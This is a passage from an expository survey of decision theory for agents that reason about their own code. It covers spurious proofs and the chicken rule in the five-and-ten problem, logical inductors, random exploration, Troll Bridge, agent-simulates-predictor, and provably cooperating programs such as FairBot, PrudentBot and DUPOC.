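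Benson-Tilsen showed that such an agent always stores either an act's true payoff or the payoff at the top of that act's list. If it can prove a false payoff for an act, it can also prove the true one, and the two together prove that it doesn't perform the act. It can then prove any payoff whatever for that act, so it stops at the top of the list. What the agent does therefore depends only on the true payoffs, the payoff at the top of each list, and the rule for breaking ties. In the five-and-ten problem, his theorem gives these results, among others:

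| First payoff tried for taking $5 | First payoff tried for taking $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $5 if ties go to $5, otherwise $10 |
| 0 | 5 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

Suppose a programmer writes both lists in counting order, 0, 5, 10, and lets ties go to $5. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take $10, the agent would store 0 for taking $10 and either 0 or 5 for taking $5. Then $5 would win or tie, so the agent would take it. Therefore, if "the agent does not take $10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent takes $5. The programmer would have had no reason to worry about ties, since $5 and $10 aren't equal.

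An agent can also make the right choice for a bad reason. If the lists start with 0 for taking $5 and 5 for taking $10, the agent takes $10, but it relies on a spurious proof that taking $5 pays nothing.

Benson-Tilsen concluded that only a list that starts with the highest possible payoff for every act guarantees the best act, whatever the true payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm for finding an agent's best act also tries the highest payoffs first, which is why it reasons reliably about itself.

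### Limiting the length of proofs

Before he used an oracle, Slepnev considered agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. This works if the limit is high enough to include the genuine proofs, which may involve long calculations, and low enough to exclude the spurious ones. With no limit, the agent may stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the genuine one. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev criticises the limit as a "magic constant" because nobody can derive it from the world program alone.

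A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested screening out spurious proofs by rejecting any statement "if P, then Q" when the quickest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q by itself. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. A guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on fine details of the order in which the agent checks proofs, which nobody knew how to reason about.

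The commenter also suggested trusting any statement that is provable without knowing how the agent works. In the five-and-ten problem, this would pick out the genuine statements about both acts. But the world program the agent receives doesn't come with the agent's own code marked out. If the program contains a copy of the agent written in a different way, the agent may have to examine its own code to recognise the copy.

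### The chicken rule

Nesov's repair avoids the need to judge proofs. In April 2011 he stated it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If there is a proof that the agent will not perform some act, the agent performs that act at once. Theorists now call this the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. It is the strange first step in the algorithm that takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

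Suppose the system proves that an agent following the chicken rule doesn't take $10 in the five-and-ten problem. The rule then makes the agent take $10, so the proved statement is false. A sound system proves nothing false, so no such proof exists. Without the rule, such a proof could lead the agent to take $5, which would make the statement true and allow Löb's theorem to supply the proof.

This also rules out the spurious payoff. As with the false $42 for one-boxing, a proof that taking $10 pays nothing would lead to a proof that the agent doesn't take $10. So the only provable payoffs are $5 for taking $5 and $10 for taking $10, and the agent takes $10.

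The agent's own proof system can't prove that the agent takes $10. If it did, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take $5, and the rule would then make the agent take $5. We can conclude that the agent takes $10 only because we assume that the system is sound, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

In his first version of the proof, Slepnev wrote that a violation of the rule would make the system inconsistent, meaning that it would prove both a statement and its negation. Readers pointed out that it would only make the system unsound, and he corrected the post. An argument that two people worked out in the comments shows why this matters. Take Peano arithmetic and add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new system is unsound, but it is still consistent. Suppose an agent uses this system, and checks for a proof that it doesn't take $10 before checking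 for a proof that it doesn't take $5:

1. The system wrongly proves that it is itself inconsistent. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, it concludes that there is a proof that the agent doesn't take $10.
2. The system knows that the agent follows the chicken rule, so it proves that the agent takes $10 and therefore doesn't take $5.
3. The agent first asks whether there is a proof that it doesn't take $10. There isn't, because the system is consistent and has proved the opposite.
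4. The agent then asks whether there is a proof that it doesn't take $5. There is, so it takes $5.

### Why the rule needs an oracle

To follow the chicken rule, the agent has to know whether a proof exists. If it searched for one and there was none, the search would never end. The halting oracle determines whether any given program eventually stops, so the agent can instead query it about a program that searches for the proof and stops when it finds one.

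Slepnev valued the oracle mainly because it gives a clear definition of the best act that doesn't depend on a limit on proof length. The agent always returns the act that its formal system proves optimal, if there is one.

A commenter worried that the set-up might be contradictory, since the agent calls the oracle and no halting oracle can answer every question about programs that call it. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about proof searches, which don't call the oracle. The proofs are about programs that do call it, so the formal system needs some assumptions about how the oracle behaves, but it seems enough to assume that the same question always gets the same answer.

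Even with an oracle, the agent gives up if some act has no provable payoff. A reader suggested treating any unprovable payoff as zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal in worlds where it had to guess.

Later versions often omit the chicken rule and go through the possible payoffs from best to worst, which has much the same effect.

### Objections to the chicken rule

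Benson-Tilsen thought the rule was unavoidable for his class of agents but unsatisfying. The agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, and the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities.

The order in which the agent applies the rule can matter even when the proof system is sound. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in that one checks first for a proof that it doesn't defect, while the other checks first for a proof that it doesn't cooperate. Each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that it proves everything, in which case each agent would perform the first act it checked, and one would defect while the other cooperated. The system therefore can't prove that the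 two agents act alike, and the one that checks defection first gives up.

A variant of the five-and-ten problem is more troubling, because here the rule itself causes the agent to take $5. The payoffs are:

- $5 for the safe act;
- $10 for the risky act, unless it is provable that the agent does not perform the risky act;
- nothing for the risky act if that is provable.

The agent should perform the risky act. If it does, a sound system can't have proved that it doesn't, so it gets $10. But the system can prove that an agent with the chicken rule would perform the risky act only if the rule forced it to. The rule does that only when there is a proof that the agent doesn't perform the act, and in that case the act pays nothing. The system therefore proves "if the agent performs the risky act, it gets nothing", and the agent takes the $5.

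A defender could say that this world program is unfair because it pays the agent partly for what is provable about it, not just for what it does. But the agent's proofs give it no sign that anything is wrong. It finds exactly one provable payoff for each act and performs the act with the higher payoff, just as it does when it chooses well.

Another objection concerns an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. Someone could prove from a scan of its brain that the agent pictures 5, without first proving that it takes $5. If they can also prove that the agent pictures only 10 if it takes $10, then supposing that it takes $10 leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. According to this objection, the chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent looks only for proofs about its acts, not about things that accompany them, such as the number it pictures.

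This objection fails against an agent with a halting oracle. Together, the two facts about what it pictures would prove that it doesn't take $10, so the rule would make it take $10. The two facts therefore can't both be provable in a sound system. The objection is stronger against an agent that searches for a limited time, since it might find a spurious payoff before it finds the proof that would trigger the rule. Even with an oracle, the rule prevents only one kind of contradiction and doesn't explain how an agent should construct counterfactuals in general.

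### Changing the statement to be proved

New solutions to the five-and-ten problem still appear occasionally. One posted on LessWrong in 2023 turned out to be the chicken rule again, as its author acknowledged after Nesov pointed it out.

A different proposal changes what the agent tries to prove. The world program takes the agent as an input, and the agent considers a modified version of itself that returns "ten" in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before. It looks for a proof of what the world program returns when given this modified agent, and does the same for a version that returns "five". The results are 10 and 5, so the agent takes $10. The modified agent does return "ten", so the supposition isn't false and the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

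Benson-Tilsen noted in 2014 that an agent could evaluate its options correctly by putting other policies in its place. He chose not to build his agent that way because he wanted to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves.

The main reply to the proposal is that replacing the agent works in the five-and-ten problem but amounts to CDT, since it sets the agent's act and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, as Pearl's interventions do. It might therefore fail in the problems that led people to develop UDT, such as the absent-minded driver. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the predictor runs its own separately written version of the agent's code, replacing the agent at the boxes doesn't affect the prediction, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. Taking one box looks better if the world program also passes the modified agent to the predictor, but then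 whoever wrote the world program has already worked out where the agent's copies are.

The proposal's author replied that the aim was only to make simple decisions possible for agents that use proofs about themselves, and expected that an extended version could express UDT too.

Slepnev had already met the same difficulty when considering a suggestion about the order in which an agent uses its knowledge. The agent would first suppose that it performs a certain act, then add what it knows one item at a time, discarding anything that contradicts what it has so far. If it added its knowledge of the rest of the world before its knowledge of its own code, it would keep the fact that taking $10 pays $10 and discard the fact that its code returns "five". Slepnev found the idea new and interesting, but said that the hard part was describing the world without the agent. Nobody knew how to take the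 code of the world program and of the agent and find everything in the world that depends on what the agent does.

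## Do probabilities, experiments or more computing time remove the problem?

Three changes meant to get rid of spurious proofs help in some problems but make the agent do worse in others. The agent can use probabilities instead of proofs, try each act occasionally to see what happens, or think for longer before it chooses. Probabilities are a natural thing to try because people choose between $5 and $10 without proving anything.

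### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent that reasons about its own code needs probabilities for statements such as "this program returns 'five'". Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so the agent cannot be uncertain about what a fixed program returns. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

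A logical inductor works like a betting market. Each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs that follow simple rules for buying and selling. The inductor sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. If the tickets for some recognisable class of true statements stayed at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them, so the inductor has to raise their prices, often long before anyone has proofs of the statements.

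### A false belief that costs nothing

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. In each round, it uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff if it takes $5 and if it takes $10, then takes the amount with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, the agent takes $5 every time, though one would expect it to learn to take $10.

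Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes $5 and nothing if it takes $10. A bet about what happens if the agent takes $10 counts only if the agent does so, and otherwise everyone gets their stake back. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The trader's money pushes the expected payoff from taking $10 down to zero.
2. The agent takes $5.
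3. The trader was right about taking $5, and it gets its stake back on the bets about taking $10.
4. It still has most of the money, so it does the same in the next round.

Other traders may know that taking $10 pays $10, but they get their stakes back too. They never profit from the mistake, so they never have enough money to correct the price.

One reader asked whether the problem depends on such a rich trader. The reply was that a logical inductor's exact behaviour is hard to work out, so theorists often study the worst case. The reader also suggested funding other traders so that the market always gives each act some minimum probability. This wouldn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent really takes $10.

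A commenter noted that the problem goes away in this example if the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved, since it is easy to prove that taking $10 pays $10. But the example is meant to illustrate harder problems, in which the agent can't find such a proof in time and has to generalise from experience.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own acts as well as their observations. These agents choose as EDT recommends, so they need the probability of an observation given each act, which is undefined for an act that the agent is sure not to perform. The paper therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero. The agent meets this requirement if it gives some probability to a hypothesis on which everything happens at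 random.

This gives the quantity a value, but the value may be wrong. Suppose the agent takes $10 only under the random hypothesis, which makes payoffs of $0, $5 and $10 equally likely. The agent then expects an average of $5 from taking $10, which is no better than taking $5. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their agents learn to predict accurately the results of the acts they perform. The agents then settle on policies that are nearly the best according to their own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about acts they never perform.

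### Trying each act at random

The obvious remedy is to make the agent take each amount at random, say 1% of the time. The trader who bets that $10 pays nothing now loses money whenever the agent takes $10. The agent learns what $10 is worth and takes it on nearly every round.

Random trials can be dangerous, since an agent that makes many decisions will eventually try something disastrous. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a larger problem is that the agent can now take $10 either because it expects more from doing so or because a random trial requires it, and the consequences can differ depending on the reason.

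Suppose the agent gets whatever amount it takes, plus a bonus of $100 multiplied by the probability that it will take $5, according to its own logical inductor. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it can't tell when a random trial is coming. The payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff if it takes $5 this time | Payoff if it takes $10 this time |
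|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 in 99% of rounds | $104 | $109 |
| Takes $10 in 99% of rounds | $6 | $11 |

In both rows, taking $10 pays $5 more than taking $5. The agent learns this from its trials and comes to take $10 nearly always, averaging about $11. Nearly always taking $5 would have averaged about $104. For the same reason, this kind of agent learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally capable opponent that tries to imitate it.

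A causal theorist could say that the agent has learned what it should. A random trial cuts the link between an act and its usual causes, as Pearl's interventions do, so it measures what the act causes. But the agent was supposed to follow EDT, and whoever added the random trials did not mean to change its decision theory.

### What learners settle on in Newcomb's problem

A value-based learner works by trial and error, estimating the reward from each act and increasingly favouring the act with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove a general result about what such a learner can settle on if its rewards depend on its policy (the probability it gives each act) as well as on its act.

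In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p with which the agent takes one box. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The expected rewards are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one for every value of p, but an agent that follows the policy averages 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box (p = 1).

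Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if, for an agent with that policy, every act the agent might choose is among the best. They show that if a learner keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other, it would eventually estimate that another act was better and switch. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that almost always takes one box gets about 10 each time it does so, but about 15 when it occasionally tries both. So it moves towards taking both boxes, the only ratifiable policy, and ends up with 5.

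A learner that stops experimenting can settle on any single act, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It can also keep taking $5 in the five-and-ten problem, because it no longer checks what $10 is worth. Random trials prevent that mistake, but they halve the agent's reward in Newcomb's problem.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, even if the agent tries to randomise. A learner that tries taking both boxes then usually finds the opaque box empty, so it learns that taking only the opaque box pays more. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose using pseudo-random numbers, so that someone who has read its code knows only the probabilities.

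Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the other one. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimate cannot follow this policy, so it never settles. Other learners adjust their probabilities more gradually. In experiments on a slightly altered version of the problem, they usually found the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues prove that even these learners fail to settle in another problem, which has three acts.

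They mention that an agent could learn the value of whole policies instead of acts, the same change that turned UDT1 into UDT1.1. This avoids the trouble in principle, but they don't know how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes a working agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent uses sets of hypotheses and plans for whichever hypothesis gives the lowest expected reward.

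### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem that affects both proofs and random trials. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version for agents that act on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic, the agent's proof system, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

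- 10 for crossing safely;
- 0 for staying on this side;
- −10 for crossing when the troll blows up the bridge.

The agent performs the act with the highest provable payoff, and stays if there is a tie. It can easily prove that staying pays 0, so it will cross only if it can prove that crossing pays 10. Nearly everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent would get 10 if it crossed. But it can prove that crossing pays −10:

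1. Suppose the system proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It must then have a proof that crossing pays 10.
3. The two proofs together imply that the agent doesn't cross. But the system can also verify that an agent with the second proof does cross, so the system is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if the statement in step 1 is provable, it is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves the statement.

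The agent doesn't cross. Demski objects only to the reason for this choice, not to the choice itself, since the agent can't prove that its own system is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. To cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own system was consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Demski replied that a chess player who considers an unusual move should work out where it leads, without assuming that she must have gone mad to play it and will play the rest of the game badly. If she assumed this, she might reject a good move only because she never makes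 it.

### The bridge with probabilities and random trials

In the probabilistic version, the agent makes a clear mistake. It compares expected utilities, but it also follows a form of the chicken rule that makes it cross at once if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent can't rule this out, but it might reasonably put the chance at 1%. Crossing would then be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

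An agent that uses probabilities still refuses to cross, provided it gives probability 1 to whatever is provable. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can cross only because of the chicken rule. If it does, the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, whatever chance it would otherwise have given to an explosion. It would turn down the 10 from a safe crossing even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit.

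Random trials don't help, because the troll can treat randomness as another dumb reason to cross and blow up the bridge. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then discover the proof and stop crossing.

A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can also fail here. If it crosses only in random trials, every crossing ends in an explosion, so it learns to stay. But if it starts out optimistic, it crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Demski therefore thinks the problem is mainly about agents that reason logically.

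*Musings on Exploration* discusses a version with payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, in which the troll acts only on random trials. It argues that the example isn't a good objection to random trials, because a similar problem could probably be designed for almost any agent. But that argument doesn't explain how the agent should reason at the bridge. Demski sees a catch-22 in which agents that act on proofs need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes the proof about the bridge possible. He leaves open whether to look for another approach or to accept that some problems are too hard.

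### When the agent can calculate the prediction

More computing time helps an agent that needs to finish a long proof, but it can hurt an agent that faces a predictor. In a problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has more computing time than the predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can run for a million steps and the agent can run for a billion. The agent uses some of its time to work out the forecast:

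```
def agent():
    forecast = predictor()
    box_b = 1000000 if forecast == "one" else 0
    # compare one box with both boxes
    if box_b > box_b + 1000:
        return "one"
    else:
        return "two"
```

The predictor can't run this program to the end, because the program runs the predictor, but the predictor can read the code and look for a short proof of what the agent will do. Whatever the forecast is, `box_b` can't be greater than `box_b + 1000`, so the agent returns "two". The predictor finds this proof in a few steps and leaves box B empty. The agent correctly calculates that box B is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

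An agent with less computing time could do better. If it couldn't work out the forecast and knew only that the predictor was 99% accurate, it would take one box. If the predictor could prove that the agent would do so, box B would contain the million.

Some algorithms that fit Dai's description of UDT take both boxes, although people often say that UDT takes one. His definition of UDT1 doesn't specify the mathematical intuition M, which estimates what follows from each output. If M can run the predictor, it can assign probability 1 to the forecast before it evaluates any output. M then treats the contents of box B as fixed, so the algorithm takes both boxes. UDT1.1 can fail in the same way. It chooses a whole policy before looking at its input, but that doesn't help here, because the agent has no input and gets the forecast by calculation. One could require M to let the forecast vary with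 the output even after calculating it, but that would need a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has.

More reasoning power can also make one agent's advice to another worse. *A different angle on UDT* discusses the algorithm that picked Med as the best act for a program that always returns Low. With Peano arithmetic, this algorithm reasons reliably about itself. But if it used ZFC, the much stronger standard axioms of mathematics, to advise an agent that relies on Peano arithmetic, it would recommend bad acts. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and this can be enough to prove that the weaker agent doesn't perform certain acts. Any payoff then follows from the false assumption that the agent performs one of them.

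### Unlimited computing power

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the highest reward. It treats itself as outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence.

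They test joint AIXI on a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the act. Joint AIXI treats its acts as evidence, so a hypothesis that predicted the acts well gains weight even if it is wrong about the rewards. Because AIXI is more powerful than any program it considers, its hypotheses may all fail to describe how it chooses its acts.

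The proof assumes that an adversary picks the acts, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those acts itself. Joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop without producing any more output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling them to add up to 1 partly solves the problem. Joint AIXI then learns to predict any environment that involves no chance, whatever acts the adversary picks. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open question. A verbal description of an agent that "predicts itself as part of the world" would probably not mention this rescaling.

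Other versions of AIXI use an oracle that lets an agent reason about agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this resolves the problems they found, although the agent still has unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that predict each other. These agents can treat their own acts as evidence about similar agents, so they can cooperate with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers call FDT and policy-based EDT important alternatives but leave them out, partly because they are hard to formalise for an agent that makes a series of decisions.

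### Learning something by calculation

An agent that runs the predictor learns what is in box B as surely as if it had looked inside. UDT gives an agent a way to avoid being misled by an observation, but not by a calculation. This is the second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

In its example, an agent takes $5 or $10. It knows the value of a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while a much more powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would take $5 if the bit were 0. Two of its possible policies are:

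- always take $10: $10 on average
- take $5 if the bit is 0 and $10 if it is 1: 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50 on average

An agent that uses a logical inductor learns to take $10 every time. When the bit is 0, the agent has nothing to gain from the forecast. When the bit is 1, it can't affect what it would do if the bit were 0. Before learning the bit, it would want to commit to the second policy.

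People with secrets face similar problems. Someone who refuses to discuss a subject only when she knows a secret about it gives the secret away, so it may be worth refusing at other times too.

If the bit were an ordinary observation, UDT1.1 would choose the second policy using the probabilities the agent had before it saw the bit. A logical inductor's probabilities change as it calculates, but it doesn't arrive at them by updating a fixed set of initial probabilities, so the agent has no such set to return to. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem, which they call logical updatelessness.

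### How early should the agent settle its policy?

A proposed cure is to have the agent settle its policy before it has reasoned too far:

1. It thinks for a short, fixed time and estimates how well each policy would do. A policy now specifies what to do for each possible result of its later calculations.
2. It chooses the policy with the highest estimate.
3. It continues to think, then does what the policy prescribes.

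Suppose the agent with a billion steps chooses its policy after 10,000. It hasn't had time to work out the forecast, but it knows that the predictor is 99% accurate, so the policy "take one box, whatever I calculate later" looks best. The predictor can run these 10,000 steps, so it forecasts one box and fills box B. The agent may later calculate that box B contains the million, but it still takes only one box.

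The fixed time is hard to choose. If another predictor needs only 1,000 steps, an agent that thinks for 10,000 can work out the predictor's forecast before settling on a policy, and will again take both boxes. But an agent that settles much earlier may not have learned enough about the problem. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. An agent that hasn't yet found any reason to trust the predictor might estimate that accuracy at 50%. It would then value one box at $500,000 and both boxes at $501,000, and commit to taking both.

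No single time limit works against every predictor. Slepnev objected that a limit on the length of proofs is a "magic constant", and the same objection applies to a time limit.

An agent that settles on a policy early can still use what it learns later. If someone offers a bet on a distant digit of π, its policy can be to calculate the digit and bet accordingly. It should let this calculation affect its choice, but in Newcomb's problem it should ignore its calculation of the forecast. To tell the two cases apart, it has to know, before it has done much thinking, which facts depend on its policy.

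The agent must also keep to its policy after it learns more. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

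## What do rules for cooperation do when the players can read each other's code?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may read the agent's code, but the agent usually can't read the predictor's. If two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code, each is both an agent and a predictor.

In this version of the game, two people each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". They play once. As before, each person gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

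The program CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. Defecting against either one scores 1 point more than cooperating. But an opponent that reads code may defect in response to a program that defects.

The simplest program that uses its opponent's code is CliqueBot, which cooperates if that code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two economists published versions of it in the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two CliqueBots form what he called a program equilibrium, in which neither person can gain by submitting a different program. If one of them replaced her CliqueBot, the other CliqueBot would defect, and she would get at most 1 instead of 2.

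CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the two programs defect against each other. A more sensible rule would be "cooperate if the other will cooperate with me".

### Does the rule go round in circles?

The obvious way for a program to follow this rule is to run the opponent's program with its own code as input and copy the result. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns an answer.

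The verbal rule also doesn't determine what two of its followers should do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit it. If both cooperate, each is cooperating with a cooperator, and if both defect, each is defecting against a defector.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot that looks for a proof instead of running its opponent:

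```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "opponent(fairbot) returns cooperate":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

No opponent can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only if a sound system proves that its opponent cooperates, so it never gets 0.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The proof works even if two people wrote their FairBots separately. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

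1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 has the proof it needs and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, FairBot 1 cooperates, so A is true.
3. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by steps 1 and 2 both are true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning from the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
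6. Both FairBots have their proofs, and both cooperate.

In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem led an agent to take the smaller amount, but here it leads both players to cooperate, so each gets 2 instead of 1. This happens because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate, and defects only if there is no such proof.

The two FairBots would still cooperate if they used different programming languages, or even proof systems that contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot using Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the other using Peano arithmetic with the axiom that it is consistent.

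### The point that FairBot gives up

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because it can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot gets 2, but it could have got 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does.

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot should take advantage of an opponent that always cooperates, though some readers might think it good that it doesn't. They give the example of someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should repay the virus by spreading it. If she cared about the virus's welfare as much as her friends' health, the payoffs would change, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

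Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it passes two tests:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. The test needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both tests, it would defect against a copy of itself. Someone who stated the rule as "cooperate with those who cooperate with me, unless they cooperate with everyone" would have no reason to mention two proof systems.

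PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program in order to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose a program acts only on what is provable about how its opponent treats it. If it cooperates with FairBot and can prove this, it can also prove that FairBot cooperates in return. It can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it has no way to treat the two differently.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it plays each of the others:

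| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five, but no program does best against every possible opponent, because for any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against it while PrudentBot gets 1. They think programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes them.

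### Cooperating or defecting by default

FairBot as defined above isn't quite a program, because a search through all possible proofs might never end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that stop searching at a fixed length of k characters:

- DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. This is FairBot with a limit.
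- CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

CUPOD sounds more cooperative than DUPOC. It cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates, while DUPOC needs proof before it will cooperate. A reader of the two rules would probably guess that two CUPODs cooperate with each other and two DUPOCs defect.

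In an informal poll at several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against its own copy. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that it would find no proof and defect. Most reasoned that DUPOC would have to prove that its copy proves that DUPOC proves, and so on for ever, which no finite proof could do.

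If k is large enough, both guesses are wrong. For DUPOC, the argument is:

1. Suppose there is a proof, of at most k characters, that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy.
2. DUPOC(k) then finds a proof and cooperates, so the proved statement is true.
3. The proof system can verify from the code that this holds for every k.
4. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the system proves that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold.
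5. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

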